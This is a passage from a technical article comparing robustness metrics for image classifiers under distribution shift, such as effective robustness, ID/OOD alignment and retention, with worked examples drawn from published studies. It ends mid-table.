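| 89 trained on ImageNet, tested on variants of CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 models | +2.58 | +0.04 |
| 13 trained on YFCC, tested on variants of ImageNet | ImageNet models | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| 14 trained on LAION, tested on variants of ImageNet | ImageNet models | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The average of 0.00 for the LAION models combines small positive and negative values, from −1.10 on a set of sketches to +1.77 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The plane also predicted much better than the line on some tests. For ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 and the average error fell from 9.2 to 1.3 points. On ImageNetV2, one ID accuracy already gave an R² of 0.992, so the plane could improve the fit only slightly.

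Averages near zero are less surprising because these models were used to fit the trend. Shi and colleagues also tested models that were not used in the fit. For published CLIP models trained on LAION data, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R, it fell from 39.8 points but was still 7.5.

These results show that two ID accuracies together predict OOD accuracy well. They are weaker evidence that the training data make no difference to robustness, because a plane can absorb a real difference between the groups. Consider two invented models:

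| Training data | Accuracy on dataset 1 | Accuracy on dataset 2 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 80% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Dataset 2 | 59.5% | 80% | 70.8% |

Each model has 80% accuracy on its own kind of data, but the second does 11 points better after the shift. If the same differences in logits hold for stronger and weaker models in each group, the plane with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and a constant of −0.25 fits every model perfectly, so all of them have an effective robustness of zero. The second group might do better because dataset 2 produces more robust models, or because dataset 2 has a harder test set, so that 80% on it indicates a better model. The fit can't distinguish between these explanations.

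Shi and colleagues also note that their method requires access to the training distribution, which rules out models with private training data. They add that "OOD" tests may be more familiar to models trained on web images. Taori and colleagues had raised this problem about ImageNet-R, since a large web collection may contain paintings and sculptures.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, acknowledge the result but still use ImageNet as their only ID test, because they want to explain why CLIP models keep more of their ImageNet accuracy on its variants. That is a reasonable use of the older measure. If two models have the same ImageNet score and the task is to classify sketches, the one with higher effective robustness is the better choice, whatever the cause. Attributing the advantage to CLIP's training method would require a comparison that also accounts for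 the training data.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

A model can lose effective robustness while its OOD accuracy improves. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and measured their ID and OOD accuracy after every pass through the data. Networks pretrained on other, larger datasets rose above the trend, peaked and then drifted back towards it, even as both accuracies increased. Networks that started from random weights never rose significantly above it. Larger and more diverse pretraining datasets gave higher peaks.

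The amount of effective robustness left after fine-tuning depended on the shift. One network fine-tuned on ImageNet had none left on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Its ID accuracy was essentially the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the OOD tests and their trend lines.

The networks above the trend also made different mistakes from the reference models. Every reference model misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images, but the most accurate of the effectively robust networks got about 10% of those images right. Mania and Sra explained why accuracies fall near a line by the overlap in models' correct answers, and these networks depart from that overlap.

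Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve the gain by preventing the network from forgetting its pretraining. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, it still scored 63% on ImageNet, but its effective robustness on the shifted CIFAR-10 test was no better. Keeping the original output classes and changing the order of easy and hard examples did not preserve the gain either.

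Results from Crabbé and colleagues show that a fall in effective robustness reveals little about OOD accuracy. They fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet and averaged accuracy over five shifted test sets. The last column uses their trend line, which has a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. Arrows point from the value before fine-tuning to the value after.

| Network and pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy | OOD accuracy | Retention | Effective robustness |
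|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, YFCC | 32% → 69% | 18% → 30% | 56% → 43% | 6.7 → 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI's private data | 60% → 76% | 44% → 43% | 73% → 57% | 20.5 → 7.9 |
| ViT-L, OpenAI's private data | 75% → 85% | 72% → 67% | 96% → 79% | 37.8 → 21.3 |

Fine-tuning lowered retention and effective robustness for all three networks. It raised OOD accuracy by 12 points for the YFCC network, so rejecting fine-tuning to protect effective robustness would give up that gain. OOD accuracy hardly changed for the second network. For the ViT-L, fine-tuning involved a trade-off, since it raised ImageNet accuracy by ten points but lowered OOD accuracy by five.

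### Model size and partial correlation

Researchers can also control for ID accuracy when the training factor is a quantity, such as the number of parameters. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to create test images with 14 kinds of shift, such as snow, fog and cartoon style, at five strengths. They tested five sizes of the vision transformer DeiT3, from 22 million to 632 million parameters. Between the smallest and largest models, average accuracy at the strongest shift rose from 77% to 81%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.3% to 85.1%.

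To separate the two, Dünkel and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy, which is the correlation that remains after removing what ID accuracy predicts linearly about each. If r_SO, r_SI and r_IO are the ordinary correlations between size (S), ID accuracy (I) and OOD accuracy (O), it is

r_SO·I = (r_SO − r_SI × r_IO) / √[(1 − r_SI²)(1 − r_IO²)]

The result for the DeiT3 family was −0.358, so among models with the same ID accuracy, larger ones would tend to do slightly worse after the shift. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that the larger models' advantage is explained by their better ID accuracy rather than their additional parameters.

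A partial correlation is unstable when the factor and ID accuracy are closely related. For example, if r_SI is 0.95 and r_IO is 0.97, raising r_SO from 0.90 to 0.93 changes the partial correlation from −0.28 to +0.11. The published figure is also based on only five networks, however many shifts and strengths the calculation includes. It is reasonable evidence that size gave no large benefit beyond the trend, but weak evidence that size itself does harm.

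The same kind of correction reversed a comparison between architectures. Relative corruption error, which compares a network's loss of accuracy with AlexNet's, was lower for DeiT3 than for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network of similar size (0.61 against 0.69). This suggests that DeiT3 was more robust. But when Dünkel and colleagues subtracted the OOD accuracy predicted by a linear trend across 16 models from each network's actual OOD accuracy, ConvNeXt scored higher.

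### When controlling for ID accuracy removes a real effect

The main objection to effective robustness is that controlling for ID accuracy can remove part of the effect being studied. Taori and colleagues call ID accuracy a confounder, which usually means a common cause of the factor under study and the outcome. That description suits a comparison of published models that differ in many ways, but not an experiment in which researchers enlarge a network and its ID accuracy rises as a result. In that experiment, ID accuracy is a mediator, meaning that network size affects OOD accuracy at least partly through it, and controlling for it removes that part of the benefit.

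Changing the amount of training data moved Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models along their fitted line. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Someone who looked only at effective robustness might conclude that more data of this kind does not help under the shift.

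Comparing models at equal ID accuracy can also introduce bias. A large network usually has higher ID accuracy than a small one. If the two are equal, another factor, such as an unsuitable learning rate, may have lowered both the ID and OOD accuracy of the large network. This could produce a negative partial correlation like the one for DeiT3 even if adding parameters never reduced OOD accuracy.

The objection rules out using effective robustness alone to judge whether a training factor helps. The change in OOD accuracy is a better measure of that, and Wenzel and colleagues' advice to raise ID accuracy makes sense wherever the two accuracies rise together. Effective robustness is useful for the narrower question of whether a method raises OOD accuracy more than other ways of gaining the same ID accuracy would. A developer who can reach 90% ID accuracy with either a larger network or a special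 robustness method needs to know this before choosing the special method.

The equation linking τ and ρ lets researchers report both parts of an effect. All 17.3 points for intervention Q come from the predicted benefit of higher ID accuracy. All 5.5 points for R come from moving above the line. The split is descriptive because β comes from other models and does not measure what the ID gain caused in the model being evaluated. A method could raise ID accuracy by exploiting a shortcut that fails after the shift and improve OOD accuracy in some other way. If the two effects cancelled out, the model would be on the line and its effective robustness would be zero.

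## ID/OOD alignment: the product of two above-chance accuracies

Effective robustness discounts the part of a model's OOD accuracy that its ID accuracy predicts. ID/OOD alignment does the opposite and rewards a model for being accurate on both kinds of data. Harun and colleagues define it as

A = (ID accuracy − ID chance) × (OOD accuracy − OOD chance)

where all four quantities are fractions between 0 and 1. The name has nothing to do with aligning AI with human aims.

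Harun and colleagues added A because best-layer retention and the correlation across layers don't distinguish a strong network from a weak one. In their slides, they describe A as a measure based on raw accuracy that separates low-performing from high-performing models. Two networks already compared by retention, both trained with augmentation on 32 × 32 images, show the difference. The OOD columns are averages over eight datasets.

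| Network | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Best-layer retention | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ViT | 35.3% | 32.6% | 95.9% | 0.10 |
| 17-layer VGG variant | 74.4% | 46.7% | 86.4% | 0.32 |

The VGG network retains less, but its A is about three times as high. The two metrics can also rank whole families differently. The 12 ViTs trained on ImageNet-100 had higher average retention than the 12 ResNets but a lower average A (0.18 against 0.22). Much of the gap in A comes from ID accuracy, which averaged 52.4% for the ViTs and 59.8% for the ResNets.

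### Calculating and averaging A

Each value of A belongs to one network and one OOD dataset. A standard 17-layer VGG network, trained without augmentation on 224 × 224 images, had an ID accuracy of 80.28% on the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. A probe at its penultimate layer scored 50.51% on NINCO, a dataset of 64 classes that are not in ImageNet. Chance is 1/100 on the first and 1/64 on the second, so

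A = (0.8028 − 0.0100) × (0.5051 − 0.0156) = 0.388

which matches the published value of 0.39. The NINCO test set has only 1,176 images, and sampling error in the two accuracies gives A a margin of error of about 0.02. Anyone repeating the calculation for other datasets should know that the columns for pets and CIFAR-100 appear to be swapped between the published tables of accuracy and alignment. The swap does not affect a network's average.

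The same network's A ranges from 0.07 on aircraft types to 0.54 on STL-10. Its ID accuracy is the same for every dataset, so only the OOD factor varies, and much of that variation reflects how hard each dataset is. The network's average A over the eight datasets, 0.26, is its above-chance ID accuracy multiplied by its average above-chance OOD accuracy.

That shortcut fails when the average covers several networks. Suppose one network has above-chance accuracies of 0.9 (ID) and 0.6 (OOD) and another has 0.3 and 0.2. Their values of A are 0.54 and 0.06, which average 0.30, whereas multiplying the average accuracies gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the networks swapped OOD accuracies, both would have an A of 0.18, although the average accuracies would stay the same. Researchers therefore have to calculate A for each network and dataset before averaging.

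### Different models with the same product

With chance near zero, a model with an ID accuracy of 0.9 and an OOD accuracy of 0.4 has an A of 0.36. So does a model that scores 0.6 on both. The first retains 44% of its ID accuracy and the second retains all of it. This also happens with real networks, such as these two, both trained on 224 × 224 images:

| Network | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Best-layer retention | A |
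|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17-layer VGG, no augmentation | 80.3% | 34.9% | 63.8% | 0.26 |
| Smallest ViT, with augmentation | 60.7% | 45.8% | 93.3% | 0.26 |

The ViT's probes are 11 points more accurate on new data, but the VGG network is 20 points more accurate on ImageNet-100, so the two networks have the same A. Harun and colleagues write that a higher A indicates a weaker tunnel effect, but these networks have very different tunnels. A doesn't include the accuracy of any layer before the penultimate one, so it can't show whether an earlier layer would have done better.

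The word "alignment" is also misleading, because it suggests that A measures how closely the two accuracies agree. A model with an above-chance accuracy of 0.3 on both tests has perfect agreement but an A of only 0.09. The formula does not distinguish the ID score from the OOD score either, since swapping them leaves A unchanged.

The alignment score A can rise while OOD accuracy falls, so a higher A does not always mean better OOD generalisation. This happens when above-chance ID accuracy grows by a larger factor than above-chance OOD accuracy shrinks. When Harun and colleagues trained their larger ViT without augmentation, moving from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 images lowered its average OOD accuracy from 30.7% to 28.0% and raised its ID accuracy from 35.6% to 59.4%. Above-chance OOD accuracy fell to 0.91 times its old value and above-chance ID accuracy rose to 1.69 times, so A rose from 0.10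 to 0.15.

### Scores below chance and the number of classes

Two negative numbers have a positive product, so a model that does worse than guessing on both tests gets a positive A. On a pair of two-class tasks, accuracies of 40% and 30% give (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.02, the same as accuracies of 60% and 70%.

If only the OOD score is below chance, A is negative, and a higher ID score makes it more negative. For example, if the ID and OOD tasks each have two classes and OOD accuracy is 48%, A is −0.004 for a model with 70% ID accuracy and −0.008 for one with 90%. Fixed classifiers sometimes score below chance OOD, as the OPT models that Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI did on PAWS. This matters less for Harun and colleagues, whose published OOD accuracies are all above chance. Setting negative factors to zero would remove the problem, but would also treat a model that is systematically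 wrong like one that guesses.

The highest possible A depends on the number of classes:

maximum A = (1 − ID chance) × (1 − OOD chance)

The maximum value of A is 0.25 for a pair of two-class tasks and 0.97 for ImageNet-100 with NINCO. A model that is right 90% of the time on both tests has an A of 0.16 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. Dividing by the maximum rescales each factor to run from 0 at chance to 1 at a perfect score, and changes the two results to 0.64 and 0.81. They still differ because 90% is less impressive when guessing gives 50%.

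Even after that correction, A depends on how hard the ID test is. This matters when an experiment varies the number of training classes, because the ID test changes too. Harun and colleagues trained an 11-layer VGG network on 10,000 images divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes. The last two columns average over the OOD datasets and over training with and without augmentation.

| Training classes | ID accuracy without / with augmentation | Best-layer retention | A |
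|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.2% / 77.0% | 29.6% | 0.06 |
| 50 | 37.2% / 50.7% | 68.7% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 26.1% / 33.2% | 79.6% | 0.08 |

A is lower with 100 classes than with 50 because above-chance ID accuracy fell, as the network had to choose among more classes after seeing fewer images of each. Dividing each A by the corresponding above-chance ID accuracy gives an average above-chance OOD accuracy of roughly 26 points for 50 classes and 28 for 100, though these estimates use rounded values and the two may be equal. The lower A is therefore not evidence that the features became worse for new data.

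### Combining A with retention

A and retention relative to ID accuracy have complementary blind spots. Write x for ID accuracy and y for OOD accuracy, and suppose that chance is zero on both tests. The product is P = xy and the ratio is R = y/x, so

ln P = ln x + ln y

ln R = ln y − ln x

Adding the two equations leaves 2 ln y, and subtracting the second from the first leaves 2 ln x. The pair therefore recovers both accuracies:

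y = √(P × R) and x = √(P / R)

If the product is 0.36 and retention is 44.4%, OOD accuracy is √0.16 = 0.4 and ID accuracy is √0.81 = 0.9. With the same product and 100% retention, both accuracies are 0.6. Both metrics are needed to determine the two accuracies, because infinitely many pairs have the same product or the same ratio.

When chance is not negligible, the same algebra works with A and chance-corrected retention if both scores are above chance and the ratio subtracts each test's own chance level. It does not work with best-layer retention, whose denominator is another OOD accuracy, so A and best-layer retention alone are not enough to work out either of the accuracies in A.

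Unlike the ratio, the product stays stable when ID accuracy is close to chance. For the two-class model with 53% ID accuracy and 51.5% OOD accuracy, chance-corrected retention was too uncertain to be useful, but A is 0.03 × 0.015, or 0.00045. This correctly suggests that the model showed hardly any ability on either test.

### Geometric, harmonic and arithmetic means

The geometric mean of two accuracies is the square root of their product. It ranks models on one dataset exactly as the product does, but in units that are easier to read, since a model with 0.6 on both tests scores 0.6 instead of 0.36. The harmonic mean is 2xy/(x + y). Here are three invented models, again with chance at zero:

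| Model | ID | OOD | Product | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| K | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| L | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The harmonic mean ranks the balanced model above the unbalanced ones, the arithmetic mean does the reverse, and the product gives them all the same score. None of the three distinguishes J from L, so none can replace a measure of how performance changes under the shift.

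*Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), an evaluation of methods for recognising classes absent from training, uses the harmonic mean for this reason. The aim was high accuracy on both seen and unseen classes, and a very high score on the seen classes alone can pull up an arithmetic mean. For model J, a 10% relative increase in OOD accuracy raises the harmonic mean by about 7%, while the same increase in ID accuracy raises it by only 3%. Either change raises the product by 10%. The harmonic mean is therefore the better choice if the weaker score should count for more.

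Arithmetic means and sums of accuracy across many datasets have a similar weakness. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) notes that a sum rewards peak performance even when accuracy is inconsistent. The paper therefore also ranks models by a voting method in which each combination of dataset and perturbation has a vote.

The product shares some of this weakness when researchers average it across datasets. Suppose two networks both have an above-chance ID accuracy of 0.8. The first has OOD accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2 on two datasets, and the second has 0.5 and 0.45. The first has the higher average product (0.40 against 0.38), but the second has the higher average geometric mean (0.62 against 0.60), because taking square roots before averaging reduces the influence of the first network's one very good result.

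An arithmetic mean of the two accuracies is a model's expected accuracy if its weights match the data the model will be used on. If a share w of future examples is in-distribution, J's expected accuracy is 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w), which is higher than K's whenever w is above 0.4. The product is the same for both models, whatever the value of w.

### What the unadjusted product means

Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenworldAUC*, object to weighted accuracy because the share of familiar examples is usually unknown. They study models such as CLIP that researchers adapt to a set of "base" classes and then test on new ones. They also object to the usual score for these models, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on base and new classes. Each accuracy comes from a test in which the model chooses only among base classes or only among new ones, so the mean doesn't measure whether the model can tell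 a base image from a new one. A has the same gap, because every OOD probe in Harun and colleagues' study is trained for one dataset and chooses only among that dataset's classes.

Their replacement, OpenworldAUC, uses random pairs of one base image and one new image. It is the probability that the model classifies both correctly and gives the base image the higher score for belonging to the base classes. If the model ranked every pair correctly, OpenworldAUC would equal the product of the two accuracies, which is 0.36 for model J. If J ranked only 80% of pairs correctly, its OpenworldAUC could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.36, depending on how many of the ranking errors fell on pairs that it also misclassified.

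The plain product is the probability of being right on both one random ID example and one random OOD example. It is 41% for the 17-layer VGG network on NINCO. The alignment score A subtracts chance from each accuracy, so it is zero when either accuracy is at chance level, but it can no longer be interpreted as this probability.

### Reporting both accuracies

The simplest alternative is to report both accuracies. *TRACER* (2026), which proposes a method for fine-tuning models that match images with text, reports accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, with averages and standard deviations over three training runs. Readers can calculate any of the ratios, products or means from these figures.

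However, a list of accuracies does not rank the models. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) makes this point about benchmarks with many parts, where the full list is a useful description but doesn't support a straightforward comparison. The problem is smaller with two accuracies, because a model that is better on both tests is also better by every mean and by A, as long as its scores are above chance. If each model is better on one test, a single score can rank them only by fixing how much OOD accuracy makes up for a given loss of ID accuracy, and the right amount depends on the use.

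For two of the pretrained networks that Harun and colleagues probed, for example, the published accuracies give an A of about 0.59 for ConvNeXt V2 and 0.55 for DINO ViT-B. ConvNeXt V2 scores higher only because of its ImageNet accuracy (84.9% against 78.2%), since DINO has slightly higher average OOD accuracy (72.8% against 72.4%). Someone who wants frozen features for new datasets has no reason to count ImageNet accuracy.

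Models with similar ID and OOD accuracies can still have different internal features, and no formula that uses only the two accuracies can detect this. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) found such pairs among networks that classify graphs. In one pair, one network's features separated the classes much less clearly than the other's. In another, one network's ID and OOD features lay much further apart. The paper therefore recommends reporting measures of class separation and of the distance between ID and OOD features alongside the accuracies.

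## How a baseline can hide or reverse the effect of a training factor

A training factor, such as image resolution or training length, can change both a model's OOD accuracy and the baseline that a metric compares it with. The metric then reflects the difference between the two changes. If the baseline improves as much as OOD accuracy, the factor appears to have no effect, and if the baseline improves more, the factor appears harmful.

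### What cancels out

Suppose that a change in training raises a model's ID accuracy from 60% to 80% and its OOD accuracy from 30% to 40%.

| Measure | Before | After | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 30% | 40% | Better |
| Retention relative to ID accuracy | 50% | 50% | None |
| Points lost | 30 | 40 | Worse |
| OOD error / ID error | 1.75 | 3.00 | Worse |
| ID accuracy × OOD accuracy | 0.18 | 0.32 | Better |

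Retention stays the same because both accuracies grow by a third. In general, if a training factor multiplies OOD accuracy by g and the baseline by h, it multiplies retention by g/h. Retention therefore falls whenever h is larger than g, even if OOD accuracy rises. If OOD accuracy in this example had risen only to 33%, retention would have fallen from 50% to 41%.

Subtracting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy cancels the effect of a factor that adds the same number of points to both, but not of one that multiplies both by the same amount. For example, a factor that raises ID accuracy from 60% to 65% and OOD accuracy from 30% to 35% leaves the drop at 30 points but raises retention from 50% to 54%.

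Adding a constant to one variable, or multiplying it by a positive constant, does not change Pearson's r. A training method that raised OOD probe accuracy by a third at every layer would therefore leave the ID/OOD correlation across layers unchanged. Best-layer retention would not change either.

The product of ID and OOD accuracy can hide changes in opposite directions. If ID accuracy rises from 60% to 80% while OOD accuracy falls from 40% to 30%, the product stays at 0.24.

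The same problem affects comparisons of error. If more training halves a model's error on two kinds of text, from 40% to 20% on one and from 20% to 10% on the other, the difference between the two errors falls from 20 percentage points to 10, but their ratio stays at 2. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models with different amounts of computation and tracked how the performance gaps between test distributions changed. A constant gap could mean that extra computation helped equally on both distributions or on neither, so readers also need the absolute errors.

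### Image resolution

Harun et al. (2024) give a real example. They trained three architectures on ImageNet-100 at four image sizes, with and without augmentation, and kept each architecture's parameter count constant. Testing the models on eight OOD datasets gave 48 results for each image size. The table shows the averages, with the effect size (Cliff's delta) of the change from 32 × 32 images in brackets.

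| Image size | Best-layer retention | Correlation across layers | ID/OOD alignment (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 68.6% | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 64 × 64 | 69.8% (0.002) | 0.83 (0.023) | 0.20 (0.326) |
| 128 × 128 | 77.3% (0.171) | 0.88 (0.240) | 0.28 (0.567) |
| 224 × 224 | 78.4% (0.198) | 0.88 (0.280) | 0.30 (0.625) |

On the scale that Harun and colleagues use, increasing image size from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 has a small effect on retention and correlation but a large effect on alignment. A randomly chosen result at the larger size has higher retention than one at the smaller size about 60% of the time, and higher alignment 81% of the time. Increasing the size only to 64 × 64 has no detectable effect on retention but raises alignment by half.

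Harun and colleagues suggest that best-layer retention and the ID/OOD correlation obscure the role of resolution because, unlike alignment, they are normalised by the best OOD accuracy. This is true of retention. The correlation is not divided by the best accuracy, but it is also unaffected by the overall level of the OOD curve.

The published accuracies support part of this explanation. Across the six networks, average OOD accuracy at the penultimate layer rose from 29.4% to 43.1%. That is a relative gain of 47%, compared with only 14% for best-layer retention. The results for individual networks show another reason for the small effect on retention. Arrows in the figure point from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 images.

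| Network | Augmentation | OOD accuracy | Best-layer retention | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17-layer VGG | No | 22.4% → 34.9% | 46.2% → 63.8% | 0.10 → 0.26 |
| 17-layer VGG | Yes | 36.0% → 51.9% | 66.0% → 89.1% | 0.22 → 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | No | 16.9% → 40.3% | 41.3% → 80.8% | 0.05 → 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 34.9% → 53.4% | 71.8% → 88.2% | 0.16 → 0.41 |
| Larger ViT | No | 30.7% → 28.0% | 92.0% → 55.3% | 0.10 → 0.15 |
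| Larger ViT | Yes | 35.6% → 50.0% | 94.6% → 93.1% | 0.13 → 0.33 |

Retention rose by 16 to 40 points in the convolutional networks, so it did not hide the benefit there. The average effect on retention is small largely because retention fell by 37 points in the ViT without augmentation. Cancellation within a network is clearest in the ViT with augmentation, where OOD accuracy rose by 14 points but retention fell slightly.

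The smallest ViT, which was not part of this comparison, shows the same two patterns. Dividing its OOD accuracy on each dataset by its best-layer retention gives the accuracy at the best layer, which makes it possible to trace where both patterns come from.

| | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 35.28% → 60.72% | 36.48% → 62.50% |
| OOD accuracy, penultimate layer | 32.59% → 45.80% | 32.32% → 31.98% |
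| OOD accuracy, best layer (calculated) | 33.8% → 48.6% | 33.5% → 47.4% |
| Best-layer retention | 95.87% → 93.27% | 95.25% → 63.56% |
| A | 0.10 → 0.26 | 0.11 → 0.18 |

With augmentation, larger images made the penultimate layer 13 points more accurate on new data, but retention fell by 2.6 points because the best layer improved slightly more. Someone who chose between the two networks by retention would pick the one trained on small images and lose those 13 points.

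Without augmentation, larger images reduced retention by a third but barely changed OOD accuracy at the penultimate layer. They again raised OOD accuracy at the best layer by about 14 points, but this time the later layers lost the whole gain. The fall in retention therefore correctly indicates a stronger tunnel, and a user of this network could gain about 15 points by taking features from an earlier layer. The fall does not show that larger images made the penultimate layer's features worse for new data.

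Alignment has the opposite fault here, as it did for the larger ViT. Without augmentation, it rose from 0.11 to 0.18 entirely because above-chance ID accuracy increased by a factor of 1.73. Even with augmentation, ID accuracy contributed more to the increase than OOD accuracy did (a factor of 1.74 against 1.44). Resolution has a large effect on alignment partly because networks classify ImageNet-100 itself better when they train on larger images.

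Harun and colleagues trained one network for each combination of settings, so the 2.6-point fall in retention and the 0.3-point fall in OOD accuracy could both be random variation between training runs. Random variation is much less likely to explain changes of 13 points or more, particularly as the larger ViT shows the same pattern.

### Depth, pooling and the first layer

For depth, the measures disagree in the opposite way. When Harun and colleagues compared VGG networks with 11 and 17 layers, all three measures were lower in the deeper networks. The effect size was large for best-layer retention (0.539) and the correlation (0.497), but only 0.161 for alignment.

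A second change to the same VGG networks helps to explain the small effect on alignment. In networks trained on 32 × 32 images, Harun and colleagues removed the first two of the five pooling steps, which shrink the height and width of the features. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each network.

| Change | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Best-layer retention | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
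| From 11 to 17 layers | 68.5% → 70.8% | 44.6% → 37.5% | 89.2% → 69.4% | 0.28 → 0.25 |
| Removing early pooling | 58.4% → 68.4% | 34.8% → 42.7% | 69.4% → 84.4% | 0.19 → 0.27 |

Extra depth lowered OOD accuracy and removing early pooling raised it, each by between seven and eight points. A fell by only about a tenth with extra depth but rose by more than 40% without early pooling. ID accuracy rose in both cases, which offset part of the OOD loss in the deeper networks and added to the gain in the networks with less pooling.

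Retention can exaggerate the harm from depth for a similar reason. With augmentation and 224 × 224 images, the 17-layer network's penultimate layer was two points less accurate on new data than the 11-layer network's (51.9% against 53.9%), but its retention was 8.6 points lower. Part of that gap in retention comes from the 17-layer network's higher baseline, since its best layer was about 1.5 points more accurate than the 11-layer network's.

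The effect sizes themselves are also hard to compare between measures. Cliff's delta compares every result in one group with every result in the other, including results from different datasets. Suppose that a shallow network slightly outscores a deep one on each of eight datasets, and that the datasets differ far more in difficulty than the networks do in quality. Of the 64 possible comparisons, the shallow network wins the eight that involve the same dataset. The other 56 depend on which dataset is easier and split evenly. Cliff's delta is then

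δ = (36 − 28) / 64 = 0.125

which Harun and colleagues' scale calls negligible, although the shallow network won on every dataset. Alignment is prone to this because it varies so much with dataset difficulty, from 0.07 to 0.54 for a single network. Their significance test does compare matched pairs, and it gave p < 0.001 for depth on all three measures.

The size of the filter in a network's first layer, called the stem, produces yet another pattern. Harun and colleagues compared ResNet-18, which has a 7 × 7 stem, with the 17-layer VGG, which has a 3 × 3 stem. The ResNets had lower average retention (66.7% against 76.7%) and lower alignment (0.21 against 0.27), but there was no significant difference in correlation. Adding the ViTs, which cut images into 8 × 8 patches, changes the order:

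| Stem | Best-layer retention | A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 (VGG) | 76.7% | 0.27 |
| 7 × 7 (ResNet) | 66.7% | 0.21 |
| 8 × 8 (ViT) | 85.4% | 0.17 |

The largest stem ranks best by retention and worst by alignment. Neither ranking isolates the effect of the stem, because the architectures also differ in many other ways, such as parameter count (20 million for the VGG network and 11 million for ResNet-18).

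### Which factor matters most

Harun and colleagues also ranked eight factors by importance. They trained a statistical model to predict each of their three measures from properties such as image size, depth and the number of training classes. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input, and fitted a line to each factor's contributions. A steep positive slope means increasing the factor strongly raises the predicted score.

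The number of training classes had the largest positive effect on retention and correlation, whereas resolution had the largest on alignment. Augmentation had the second-largest positive effect on all three measures, and each factor's effect had the same direction on all three. Larger images therefore help on every measure, but whether someone with a limited budget should collect larger images or more classes depends on the measure.

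Harun and colleagues again attribute the different rankings to normalisation. ID accuracy is probably another cause, since adding classes makes the ID test harder, as it did in their experiment with 10, 50 and 100 classes. Extra classes therefore pull alignment down by making the ID task harder, and larger images pull it up by making the task easier, whatever either does to OOD accuracy.

The ranking for alignment is also the least reliable of the three, because the statistical model accounted for only 44% of the variation in alignment, compared with 62% for retention and 73% for correlation. And a single slope cannot represent a factor that helps some networks and harms others, as resolution did with retention in the convolutional networks and in the ViTs without augmentation.

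### Training length

In a study published in August 2026, Ponnock found an effect whose sign depends on the baseline. Ponnock trained small vision transformers on ImageNet-100 in three ways. The first group started from random weights. The second started from the weights of a pretrained "teacher" network and was then fine-tuned. The third started from random weights but learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each part of an image draws on every other part during processing.

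Ponnock trained each kind of network three times, changing only the random seed. Training stopped once ID accuracy on a validation set had gone 25 epochs without a meaningful improvement. The three attention-copying runs stopped at epochs 145, 220 and 290.

Averaged over four shifted versions of ImageNet, the attention-copying networks retained less of their ID accuracy than the fine-tuned ones did. The gaps in the three original runs were 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, and were smaller in runs that stopped later. Ponnock also trained 12 attention-copying networks with an added penalty that made their attention more varied. Across all 15 runs, the correlation between stopping epoch and retention was 0.978. When Ponnock repeated the three original runs for the full 300 epochs, the gaps fell to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points. Ponnock concludes that the original gap came largely from stopping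 too early.

Ponnock then replaced the ratio with the distance from a fitted trend, measured on the probit scale and averaged over the four shifted test sets. The table shows the results for three choices of reference networks. A positive gap means the fine-tuned network did better than the attention-copying network with the same seed. Gaps in the first row are differences in retention, written as fractions, and the rest are in probits.

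| Measure | Correlation with stopping epoch | Gap, stopped at 145 | Gap, stopped at 220 | Gap, stopped at 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | +0.978 | +0.058 | +0.032 | +0.018 |
| Distance from trend, all 24 networks | −0.562 | −0.018 | −0.012 | +0.053 |
| Distance from trend, fine-tuned and random-start networks | −0.854 | −0.084 | −0.046 | +0.042 |
| Distance from trend, the same plus the three original attention-copying runs | −0.689 | −0.034 | −0.026 | +0.052 |

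Longer training makes these networks more robust when measured by performance retained, but less robust when measured by distance from the trend, where two of the three gaps change sign.

One shifted test set, ImageNet-Sketch, shows how this happens. It contains drawings of all 100 classes, so the ordinary ID accuracy is the right denominator. The next table covers the run that stopped at epoch 145 and its full-length repeat. Its predictions come from a simplified version of Ponnock's second trend, a probit line through the average random-start network and the average fine-tuned one.

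| | Epoch 145 stop | Full 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 82.5% | 88.5% |
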